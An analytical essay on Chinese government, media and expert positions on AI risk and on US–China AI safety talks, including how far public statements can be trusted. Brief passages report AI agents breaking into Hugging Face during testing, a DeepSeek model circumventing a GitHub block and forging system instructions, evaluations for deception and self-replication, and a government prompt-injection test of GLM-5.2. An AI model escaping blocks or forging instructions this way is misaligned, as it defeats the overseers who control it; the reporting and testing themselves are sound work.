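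Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", but also says it should serve the well-being of all humanity. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) lists the dangers he describes. "Hostile forces" could use faked videos and automated social media accounts to spread political rumours and divide society. Foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. AI is also getting better at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards.

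In most of these cases, the danger is what people, often foreigners, might do to China with AI. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cyber threats. Digi24 contrasts his concerns with the American debate, which has focused more on systems escaping human control.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the article shows that Beijing approaches safety talks as an adversary, not a partner in a shared humanitarian task. He expects China never to trade away control of its data or its political security for an international safety agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings draws the more practical lesson that Beijing needs to move faster in using AI to find and defend its own weaknesses. Dima (2026) reports both views in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*.

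Gao is probably right about Chen, but one article by the official whose job is to look for foreign threats doesn't establish the whole government's position. Less than two weeks later, China agreed to the incident channel. That agreement is consistent with Chen's concerns, since a government can warn a rival about an accident without handing over its data. Some of Chen's fears also overlap with American ones. An AI system that makes cyberattacks cheap is dangerous to both countries if a criminal group obtains it.

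### Diplomats and the commerce ministry

Chinese diplomats talk much less about rivalry. In June 2026, when a reporter asked about the US–China race, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and should not "slide into competition and confrontation", China Daily reported.

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, was more willing to talk of a race. Before Trump's visit in May, he said the two countries should have a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off", according to aisafetychina. He assumes both countries will keep developing AI quickly, and proposes that each take precautions first to manage risk while they compete.

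The ministry's best-known statement of 2026 was about a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who had earlier proposed the "entente strategy", made the call in an essay published on 12 September. He said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, and prevent copying of American models. He thought these measures could considerably widen the American lead within three to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down.

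Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents his remark as a response to the calls for a slowdown, which makes him sound as if he was dismissing fears about AI itself.

The Chinese version is different. Yicai reports that Guo was asked about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States. His phrase, *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi*, is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". He was objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat and said nothing about how fast anyone should develop AI.

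On 15 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry came nearer to rejecting the proposal. It said that AI governance required true multilateralism and that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution by themselves, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. The ministry was objecting to who would decide, and left open whether slower development would be a good idea. In public, at least, Trump was more firmly against a slowdown, calling the efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

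China's Commerce Ministry is mostly concerned with restrictions on Chinese companies. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The ministry replied the next day in a statement translated in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of the industry. The ministry had earlier complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism" when Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

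These complaints matter for the talks because AI is currently part of the economic and trade consultations, which include the Commerce Ministry. Its officials may want to discuss safety, but they also have a direct interest in persuading Washington to lift restrictions.

### State media set conditions

State media have been more hostile than the diplomats. The Global Times, a party-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. In a second article, it said he was using public interest and national security as cover for protecting his company's market position. The first criticism has some basis, since he proposed measures to hold China back. The second questions his motives, but a slowdown could be a good idea even if he profited from it.

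The clearest case of talk about AI risk serving as a move in the rivalry came two weeks earlier. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that before any "substantive" AI talks, the United States would have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the tone as strident.

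Asking for equal rules is reasonable, and a scientist who cared only about safety might do the same. But that scientist would be unlikely to make the other side's compliance a condition for discussing safety. The talks went ahead in September anyway, so either the condition was a bargaining position or the government had not set it.

Official media can also be friendly. Just before the May summit, the People's Daily listed AI safety risks, alongside climate change, among the challenges that China and the United States share. Editors may be matching their tone to the state of the relationship, which would explain both the warmth in May and the hostility in late August.

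### Three scholars compared

Affiliated experts have made the most detailed Chinese proposals for the talks. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work at CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds Track 2 talks with Brookings. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. All three want talks but disagree on some points.

| | Main risks | Race framing | What to discuss | Chips and other restrictions |
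|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Misuse by non-state actors, and accidents that look like attacks | It hides how connected the two countries' AI is and adds to mistrust | Testing methods, incident reporting, emergency contacts | No new restrictions just before a dialogue |
| Sun | AI in nuclear command, agents out of control, terrorism | Thinking of safety in terms of relative advantage leaves less room to cooperate | Nuclear red lines, cross-border risks, jobs | Some are justified, unless the test is whether they slow China |
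| Cai | Cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control of autonomous systems | Seeking safety through a technological lead may make both less safe | Incident reporting, model testing, crisis communication | Security is no excuse for restricting all civilian AI and cloud services |

Xiao writes that when OpenAI's agents recently broke into Hugging Face during testing, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them. She argues that this shows how capable AI agents are becoming and why countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. It is a good example of mutual benefit, but the help came from a published model and did not require the two governments to cooperate.

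She proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither country would accept. She also wants designated contact points for AI emergencies, because one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack. She criticizes Beijing as well as Washington, saying that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has left the Americans to shape much of it.

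She lists export controls among the American policies that undermine the dialogue, but she asks only for a pause in new restrictions just before each round. The United States made no such pause in November, when it tightened the chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Sun wants to build on the agreement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons by extending it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed rules for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so China and the United States would have to agree on which uses to forbid. His essay in a CISS collection is about how the two countries can make the "cake" of AI cooperation bigger, according to the contents page of the Chinese edition. That framing contradicts the view that AI is a zero-sum contest between them.

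Asked about Amodei's essay, Sun said that security and intellectual property could be legitimate grounds for measures against chip smuggling, model copying and similar practices, a concession that is rare in Chinese comments on American restrictions. He said such measures become competition policy if the final test is whether they slow China's progress. In his view, the two countries agree that AI should be safe but disagree about how safety relates to development and who writes the rules.

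Cai is more wary of American rules. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into tests and compliance systems that the United States had designed alone. She wants both sides to exchange information on equal terms and to include developing countries. The November rule on overseas data centres made her objection to restrictions on cloud services more relevant.

At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for Track 1 talks on AI to resume. The next month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Both appeals were brief and came while official talks were stalled, and they reveal little about either speaker's view of chips. Fu's emphasis on catastrophe is closest to the view that some risks lie outside the rivalry, but someone who holds that view may still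 want China to win in every other area.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is tied to Chen's Ministry of State Security. In an essay published the day Trump arrived in Beijing, its writers warned that loss of control over AI could cause disasters, including nuclear, biological and financial ones. Like Chen four months later, they mentioned the American model Mythos, but they treated it as an example of a global problem, while he treated it as a foreign threat to China. The tone may differ because the essay came out just before a summit and Chen was writing for a domestic readership. Still, people in the same part of the state described the same model both as a reason to cooperate and as a reason to be on guard.

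CICIR's essay and Cai differ on who should lead AI governance. The essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to bring the world to an effective system. Cai does not want governance to become a closed club of a few technological powers. Xi's public position is closer to Cai's, but the bilateral dialogue he agreed to fits the essay's view better.

Xiao described another obstacle in her March essay. She thinks Western officials tend to see trust as something that rules and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese officials tend to see it as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, American officials will offer procedures to build trust, but Chinese officials will want some trust before accepting them. In an assurance game, that could stop either side from moving first. Xiao proposes starting with limited exchanges that reduce the chance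 of miscalculation and do not depend on broad trust.

### AI as a tool of American power

Other Chinese writers think AI serves American dominance. After ChatGPT became popular, Huang Rihan, a journalism professor, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, wrote in a Chinese security journal that the United States was using its leadership in AI to maintain its hegemony, and that the technology would divide the world into "haves and have-nots". They also feared that Western countries would use it to manipulate public opinion in China.

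Xi had described AI as a chance for China to "overtake on the curve", or pass the leader when the road turns. Huang and Yao thought this would be difficult. They wanted China to create regional organisations that would share AI technology and training data with other countries, as a counterweight to a US-led alliance of democracies. Rebecca Arcesati, who discusses their article with Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, says such pessimism became more common after Washington began restricting chips.

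A professor of journalism and a student have little authority, but officials with much more now say similar things. Chen, in warning about monopolised standards, and the Commerce Ministry, in referring to "AI hegemonism", both treat American leadership as a danger in itself. Xi's plans to share AI with developing countries also resemble the article's main recommendation, though he may not have got the idea from it, since China had courted those countries for decades.

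The same institution can produce both the hegemony argument and the proposals for cooperation. A commentary from the Fudan University centre where Cai is deputy director describes the American debate on chips as a "binary logic" of keeping the United States dominant and stopping China from catching up. According to the commentary, Washington compromised by approving some chip sales because it wanted to keep the Chinese market without giving China a reliable supply of computing power.

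A writer who believes this may still want an incident channel, just as an American who distrusts Beijing may want one. The belief becomes an obstacle when people treat every safety proposal as evidence of containment. If a Chinese negotiator thinks American testing standards exist to keep Chinese models off the market, making the standards technically better will not help, but having experts from both countries write them might.

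### Military AI under human control

China's official position is that humans must stay in control of military AI. In September 2025 the executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council that countries should prevent "the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention". CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports that he also warned of terrorists and criminal networks using AI.

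The Defence Ministry says much the same. On 11 March 2026, spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, to avoid a "technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government then told agencies to stop using its products (Jang, *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

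Jiang's answer was therefore a convenient criticism of the Pentagon. But it also matched what Ma had said six months earlier, before the dispute, so the ministry is less likely to have invented the principle for the occasion.

Human control still allows armed forces to use AI. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become "an irreversible trend", and called for it to be responsible (Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026)). Chen went further in his September article, writing that American use of AI in the Israel–Iran war showed that warfare had fundamentally changed. He wrote that a state whose algorithms find targets more accurately can take the initiative on the battlefield.

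These aims are compatible in principle, because software can find a target and an officer can decide whether to fire. But an army that wants the initiative will want quick decisions, and an officer with a few seconds to approve each target has little control. Neither Jiang nor Shen said how much time or information a human should have.

Jiang, Shen and Ma were speaking to journalists and foreign diplomats, and Chen is a civilian. Chinese officers may be more doubtful about AI when they write for one another, since they have to rely on the systems in battle. An officer who worries that a model will misidentify a target has a reason unrelated to diplomacy to keep a human in charge.

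After Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding that humans would stay involved in any military decision AI makes. Chinese officials had already been saying something close to this for more than a year, so Xi would have given up little by agreeing to it. He would give up more if the two governments went on to define what a human must know and do before a weapon fires.

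## How far public statements in China can be trusted

If Xi gave up little by agreeing that humans should control military AI, the agreement is weak evidence of what he would do once restraint required a large sacrifice. Sceptics have the same doubt about most of what Chinese officials and scientists say about AI risk.

According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, sensible people in China generally don't voice beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message because someone has told them to promote it. A foreign reader usually can't tell from the text whether the speaker believes the message. A scientist who thought the government's AI plans were reckless probably wouldn't publish that opinion, so published views cover a narrower range than people actually hold.

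Talk of safety can also help the country that is behind. It supports the argument that Washington should not cut off a partner's supply of chips, and it may persuade the leading country to slow down. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to seem cooperative while others can still hold it back, and can drop the pretence once it is stronger. China, a few months behind in AI and short of advanced chips, could be in that position.

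Foreign readers also distort the picture by choosing and translating the statements they like. In one essay, Yin Hejun, China's science minister, called AI a new focus of great-power competition and also asked for more international cooperation on governing it, so a reader could accurately quote either half alone. Wasil and Durgin acknowledged that their selection of statements was subjective and that they could not learn from public statements what policymakers discuss in private.

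Readers who distrust China are selective too. In 2025 there was plenty of discussion of AI's risks in China, most of it in Chinese, but Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that year he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" there. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who are anxious about losing a race mistake China's ambitions for achievements and generalize from single examples. The general public may be similarly selective. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a survey experiment on a representative American sample, found that people took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted their cooperative ones.

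### Reasons to believe some of it

Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo made many of their remarks at events in China that nobody promoted in English. This is the Logogram essay's main reply to the suspicion that such remarks are meant to fool foreigners. They would have been a very poor way to do that, and they mainly influenced Chinese opinion.

A newer example is Zeng Yi's article of 30 September 2026 in Study Times, a Central Party School newspaper that keeps party officials up to date. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Zeng argued against developing or deploying superintelligence until people can guarantee control of it. Zeng also warned of a "Chernobyl moment" if the world kept putting competition before governance and covering up problems. That message is awkward for officials whose local economies depend on AI companies. Still, Chinese writers know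 that foreign analysts read Chinese newspapers, so writing in Chinese reduces the suspicion but does not remove it.

Experts also have room to differ where the leadership has not made up its mind. Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, but not how likely people are to lose control or whether anyone should slow down to prevent it. A scientist can take almost any position on those questions without contradicting him. Andrew Yao wants red lines, Eric Xu of Huawei wants Chinese developers to speed up, and Mei Hong thinks the excitement about language models is overdone. These opinions would probably agree more if a propaganda department had assigned them, so their variety is good evidence against a single script, though it doesn't show that any particular speaker is sincere.

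Speakers can also be insincere without pressure from the party. The Logogram essay calls it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety largely to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists, especially when their interest is recent and shallow. American experts face the same temptation.

Some suspect that China talks about AI safety to slow the US. Dario Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026 partly tested this. If China had that aim, it might have welcomed the call, but its foreign ministry complained about who would decide. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls, which Beijing would have objected to anyway.

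### Five checks for a reader

None of these arguments settles whether to believe a given statement. A reader can do better by asking a few questions about it.

| Check | More believable | Less believable |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Chinese officials or engineers, in Chinese | Foreigners, in English, just before a summit |
| Date | Before the leadership took a position | Soon after a speech by Xi, in the same words |
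| Post and interests | The claim costs the speaker something | The speaker sells the remedy, or wants restrictions lifted |
| Consistency | The same worry over years, to different listeners | A new interest with few details |
| Action | The speaker's institution spends money or accepts delay | Nothing changes |

The easiest thing to check about a public statement is its date. Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed an international statement in September 2024 asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. China's government added AI to its national emergency plan in February 2025, and Xi called for an emergency response system that April. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives all three dates. The three signatories can't have been repeating Xi's instructions, but someone who first made the same request in May 2025 might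 have been.

The checks can give different results. Huang has written about superhuman machines since 2015, so he does well on date and consistency, but he does badly on action because his academy has done little safety research. Zhou began talking publicly about safety more recently, and introduced his 45-degree rule soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph, but his laboratory does a great deal of safety work. Consistency is a good guide to whether a person means what they say, but action matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on them.

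Translation causes errors even when the translator is honest. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a report on *anquan* may be about hackers, forbidden political content or losing control of AI. Zhang Bo's warning about machines with "subjective consciousness" sounds like metaphysics in English. According to the Logogram essay, he probably means a system that has long-term goals, understands its situation and can plan strategically, which is close to what Western researchers worry about.

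Even specialists who read Chinese can miss evidence of safety work. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, checked whether three Chinese organisations had kept their AI safety tests up to date. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, he concluded that one set of tests had narrowed and now dealt largely with models' factual errors. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he corrected himself after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed. A reader who finds no sign of safety work in China may have made the same mistake.

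### Why acts count for more than words

A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take unless it had the intention it claims, because the act requires a sacrifice or is binding. Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust between states on this idea. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. His main case was Mikhail Gorbachev. In Kydd's view, Gorbachev's offers of cooperation convinced the Americans only when he backed them with costly signals such as withdrawing Soviet troops from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

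In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is sincere, meaning that it would honour joint restraint. The government expects 90% of sincere states and 70% of insincere ones to state publicly that they favour restraint. It expects 60% of sincere states but only 10% of insincere ones to carry out a particular expensive act.

| What the rival does | Sincere states | Insincere states | Chance that the rival is sincere |
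|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 36 | 42 | 36 of 78, or 46% |
| Takes the act | 24 | 6 | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Does not take the act | 16 | 54 | 16 of 70, or 23% |

The statement raises the estimate from 40% to 46%, still below the 50% that even a state indifferent to its rival's gains needed in the earlier example. The act raises it well above 50%. Failing to act, shown in the last row, lowers the estimate but doesn't prove the rival insincere, because 16 of the 40 sincere states would also fail to act.

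A second statement would raise the 46% to 52% if the second speaker had reached their view independently, but would leave it at 46% if both speakers were following the same instruction. When ten Chinese officials repeat Xi's phrase about human control, their statements should therefore count as roughly one.

The estimate is also about a government, so a reader who is certain that Zeng fears superintelligence may still have little idea whether Beijing would keep an agreement to restrain it.

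Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd predicted, although volunteers have much less to lose than governments do. Yoder is less hopeful about real states. He agrees that a signal works because sending it would hurt a dishonest state, and that it needn't hurt an honest one. But the best-known ways to signal cooperation, such as cutting one's own forces, make honest states more vulnerable too, so honest states hesitate to use them. Rivals also often can't tell which of a state's concerns led to an act, so they can't tell what it shows about the concerns that matter most to them.

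Domestic policy partly gets around the first problem. Gorbachev released dissidents and let more Soviet Jews emigrate, which increased Western trust without weakening Soviet defences. A country that makes its own companies test their models takes a similar step, since the rule may delay a few products but the country can adopt it whether or not its rival does.

A 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI by when they burden the sender. A government or company can make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. It can take on a burden at the start, for example by building test facilities or requiring developers to register their algorithms. It can accept a continuing burden, such as inspections or reporting how it uses its chips. Or it can spend money first and recover some of it later, as a developer might by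 making models that are easier to understand. China has done several of these things, but some of them would not burden a state that planned to race other countries on AI.

### Rules and tests in China

China was early to adopt binding rules on public AI services. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to register any model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing it. The United States has no comprehensive federal law regulating AI.

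However, the assessments mostly cover other dangers. Zhang and colleagues explain that a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. They judge that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes. Official guidance mentions loss of control, but it isn't binding. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China does not require regular attempts to make advanced models misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

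This is the ambiguity Yoder describes. A government that cared only about censorship would have written much the same measures, so they are weak evidence of whether China would honour joint restraint on advanced AI. They do show that regulators can hold back a product until somebody has tested it, an ability they would need under any agreement.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are closer to the dangers under discussion. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models, eight of them Chinese, for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Under its framework, developers should strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a yellow line and suspend development or release if it crosses a red line.

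No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception. Most models crossed it for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI systems were gradually falling in newer models.

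The laboratory's February 2026 follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, again covers cyberattacks, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, among other risks, and adds 17 complex cyber scenarios.

A laboratory could run these tests for show, but that would be expensive, and the results don't make Chinese models look good. The tests are good evidence that people at a state-backed institution take these risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the state does. All 18 models came from other developers, and the laboratory can recommend that a company stop at a red line but cannot force it to.

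A government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also tests models. In July 2025 it published assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. Zhang and colleagues say one concern was how often people without expertise could get a coding model to produce complete attack code. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a customer often can't tell which model to avoid. The companies cooperate partly through an industry alliance, and might be less willing to do so if CAICT named the worst performers.

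### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments. They promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing afterwards. A July 2025 update, which five more companies signed, added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk fields.

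It is hard to tell whether they have kept these promises. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), and only nine models had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, adds that no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

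These figures don't show that any company broke its commitments. Many of the releases may date from before the commitments, and the companies had agreed to test their models, not to publish the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing what it found. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The commitments are a weak signal mainly because outsiders can't check them, so a company that planned to ignore them would have lost little by signing.

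Some companies have published embarrassing details anyway. Colville found that DeepSeek had been the most open. DeepSeek reported that after it blocked one of its models from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the model found another way to reach it. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. DeepSeek gained nothing obvious by admitting this, so its account is easier to believe than a general promise of safety. Moonshot and MiniMax have said less about whether their models try to leave the test environment.

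The government also limits what companies can disclose. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. A 2025 regulation requires Chinese organisations to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American law has no general requirement to tell the public either. But in the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to tell the public about the break-in, and Colville thinks that is less likely to happen in China. Beijing could know about a serious accident for months before anyone abroad did.

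### Releasing strong models openly

The strongest evidence against China's professed caution is that its companies release powerful models openly. They publish the models' weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run the models or remove their safeguards. A developer can't recall the weights once people have copied them. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that these models show the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

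Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is a strong open model with little published testing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted that Zhipu had not reported any results on agent security, meaning how well a model resists attackers while it carries out tasks. CAISI then tried to hijack the model using instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. Because the model is open, any laboratory can run tests like these without asking Zhipu.

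Beijing has commercial reasons to allow the open release of AI models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI cheaply, which produces real-world data. A government that was very worried about misuse would probably have demanded published tests first, so open release should lower an observer's estimate of how cautious China would be, but only slightly. The models have mostly been some months behind the best American ones, and officials may sincerely think they are not dangerous yet.

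That excuse gets weaker as the models improve. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up so quickly. If Beijing stopped companies from releasing their most dangerous models, that would be much more convincing than anything Chinese officials have said, because it would give up some of the influence that free models bring it abroad. But a government might also withhold a model that is good at cyberattacks to keep it for its own spies. Publishing the test results behind the decision would help foreigners tell the difference.

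### The same test for American statements

A Chinese reader has just as much reason to ask whether Americans mean what they say. When Amodei called for slower development, he wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer, so there is no way to tell whether a promise to slow down on that condition has been broken.

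American companies do better at backing their statements with action. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos from the public, although the decision also advertised how powerful the model was. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed embarrassing incidents involving their agents, though no federal law required it.

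In the United States, the binding rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China has no equivalent rule tied to what a model can do. But the US federal government, which will negotiate with Beijing, wants the states to regulate less.

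The evidence for Scott Bessent's statements is mixed. The November chip rules match what he says about keeping the American lead, so a Chinese analyst should believe that part. His proposal to exchange testing methods would require Washington to give up some of its advantage, because better testing could help Chinese companies improve their products. Neither government has announced that an exchange has taken place.

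## How expert views reach Chinese policy and the negotiating table

Scientists' warnings affect the talks only if policymakers listen, and Chinese scholars do sometimes shape China's AI rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, traced the provisions of China's first two detailed AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media, back to the people who had argued for them. He found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company policy staff had done more to shape these rules than the party's top leaders had.

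He describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create the need for a rule, and party ideology and Xi's own views affect how officials understand the problem. Scholars, think tanks, the press and companies then argue about what to do, and ministries and party bodies draft the text. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction and has the final say, but he doesn't seem to write AI rules himself.

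In one example, a 2020 Chinese magazine article drew on sociologists' research to describe how the algorithms that set food couriers' routes and delivery times exploited and endangered the couriers. Readers were outraged, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Companies had influence too, persuading regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis".

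Both regulations, however, began with the party's worry about what people see online. The sociologists added a clause to a rule that officials already wanted. Experts who fear that humans could lose control of AI have a harder job, because they must give officials a new reason to burden companies.

The US must also find the right Chinese officials to talk to. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide Sheehan wrote after Trump's May visit to Beijing, sets out which body does what.

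| Body | Main role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, leads the AI+ Initiative and coordinates AI policy between ministries |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses and oversees CAICT, which tests models |
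| Foreign Ministry | Conducts AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of Commerce | Deals with export controls |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence and helps test for software flaws |

### How a few experts got an institute

CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute, is the clearest case of people who fear catastrophic AI risks getting something from the government. The idea came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced their own institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), Chinese experts first showed public enthusiasm for a Chinese version in June 2024, on a conference panel with Max Tegmark. The next month, the party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety in their plans for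 the following five years.

The experts also had a diplomatic argument for creating a Chinese AI safety institute. The United States was preparing a meeting of national institutes in San Francisco, and foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need one even to be considered for an invitation. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward, some with websites claiming to represent the Chinese institute, and government agencies competed over who would own it. The San Francisco meeting went ahead without China, and CnAISDA launched publicly in Paris in February 2025.

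Its most prominent backers were well placed. Andrew Yao had received a public letter of praise from Xi for his scientific work, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister. But in June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget for the association. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. By comparison, the British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

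CnAISDA has no evident authority over Chinese companies and does not test models itself, although some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Contacts told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC, even though it is not formally part of the government. He could not tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

The experts took only 15 months to turn a foreign idea into a body with government support, which shows they have influence. But the body placed no burden on Chinese companies and gave Beijing a seat in international discussions, which Singer and colleagues think was the government's main reason for agreeing. The association's name suits both audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The case doesn't show that the same people could get a rule that delayed a Chinese model.

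### The risk framework of 2025

The other case, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is closer to regulation. Two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, published it in September 2025 with contributions from research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework covers nearly thirty risks and contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of models with published weights. The drafters warned that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

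The drafters also addressed loss of control, which is the first topic in an appendix on trustworthy AI. They call for a system that lets people keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the passages on extreme risks among the most important changes from the 2024 version.

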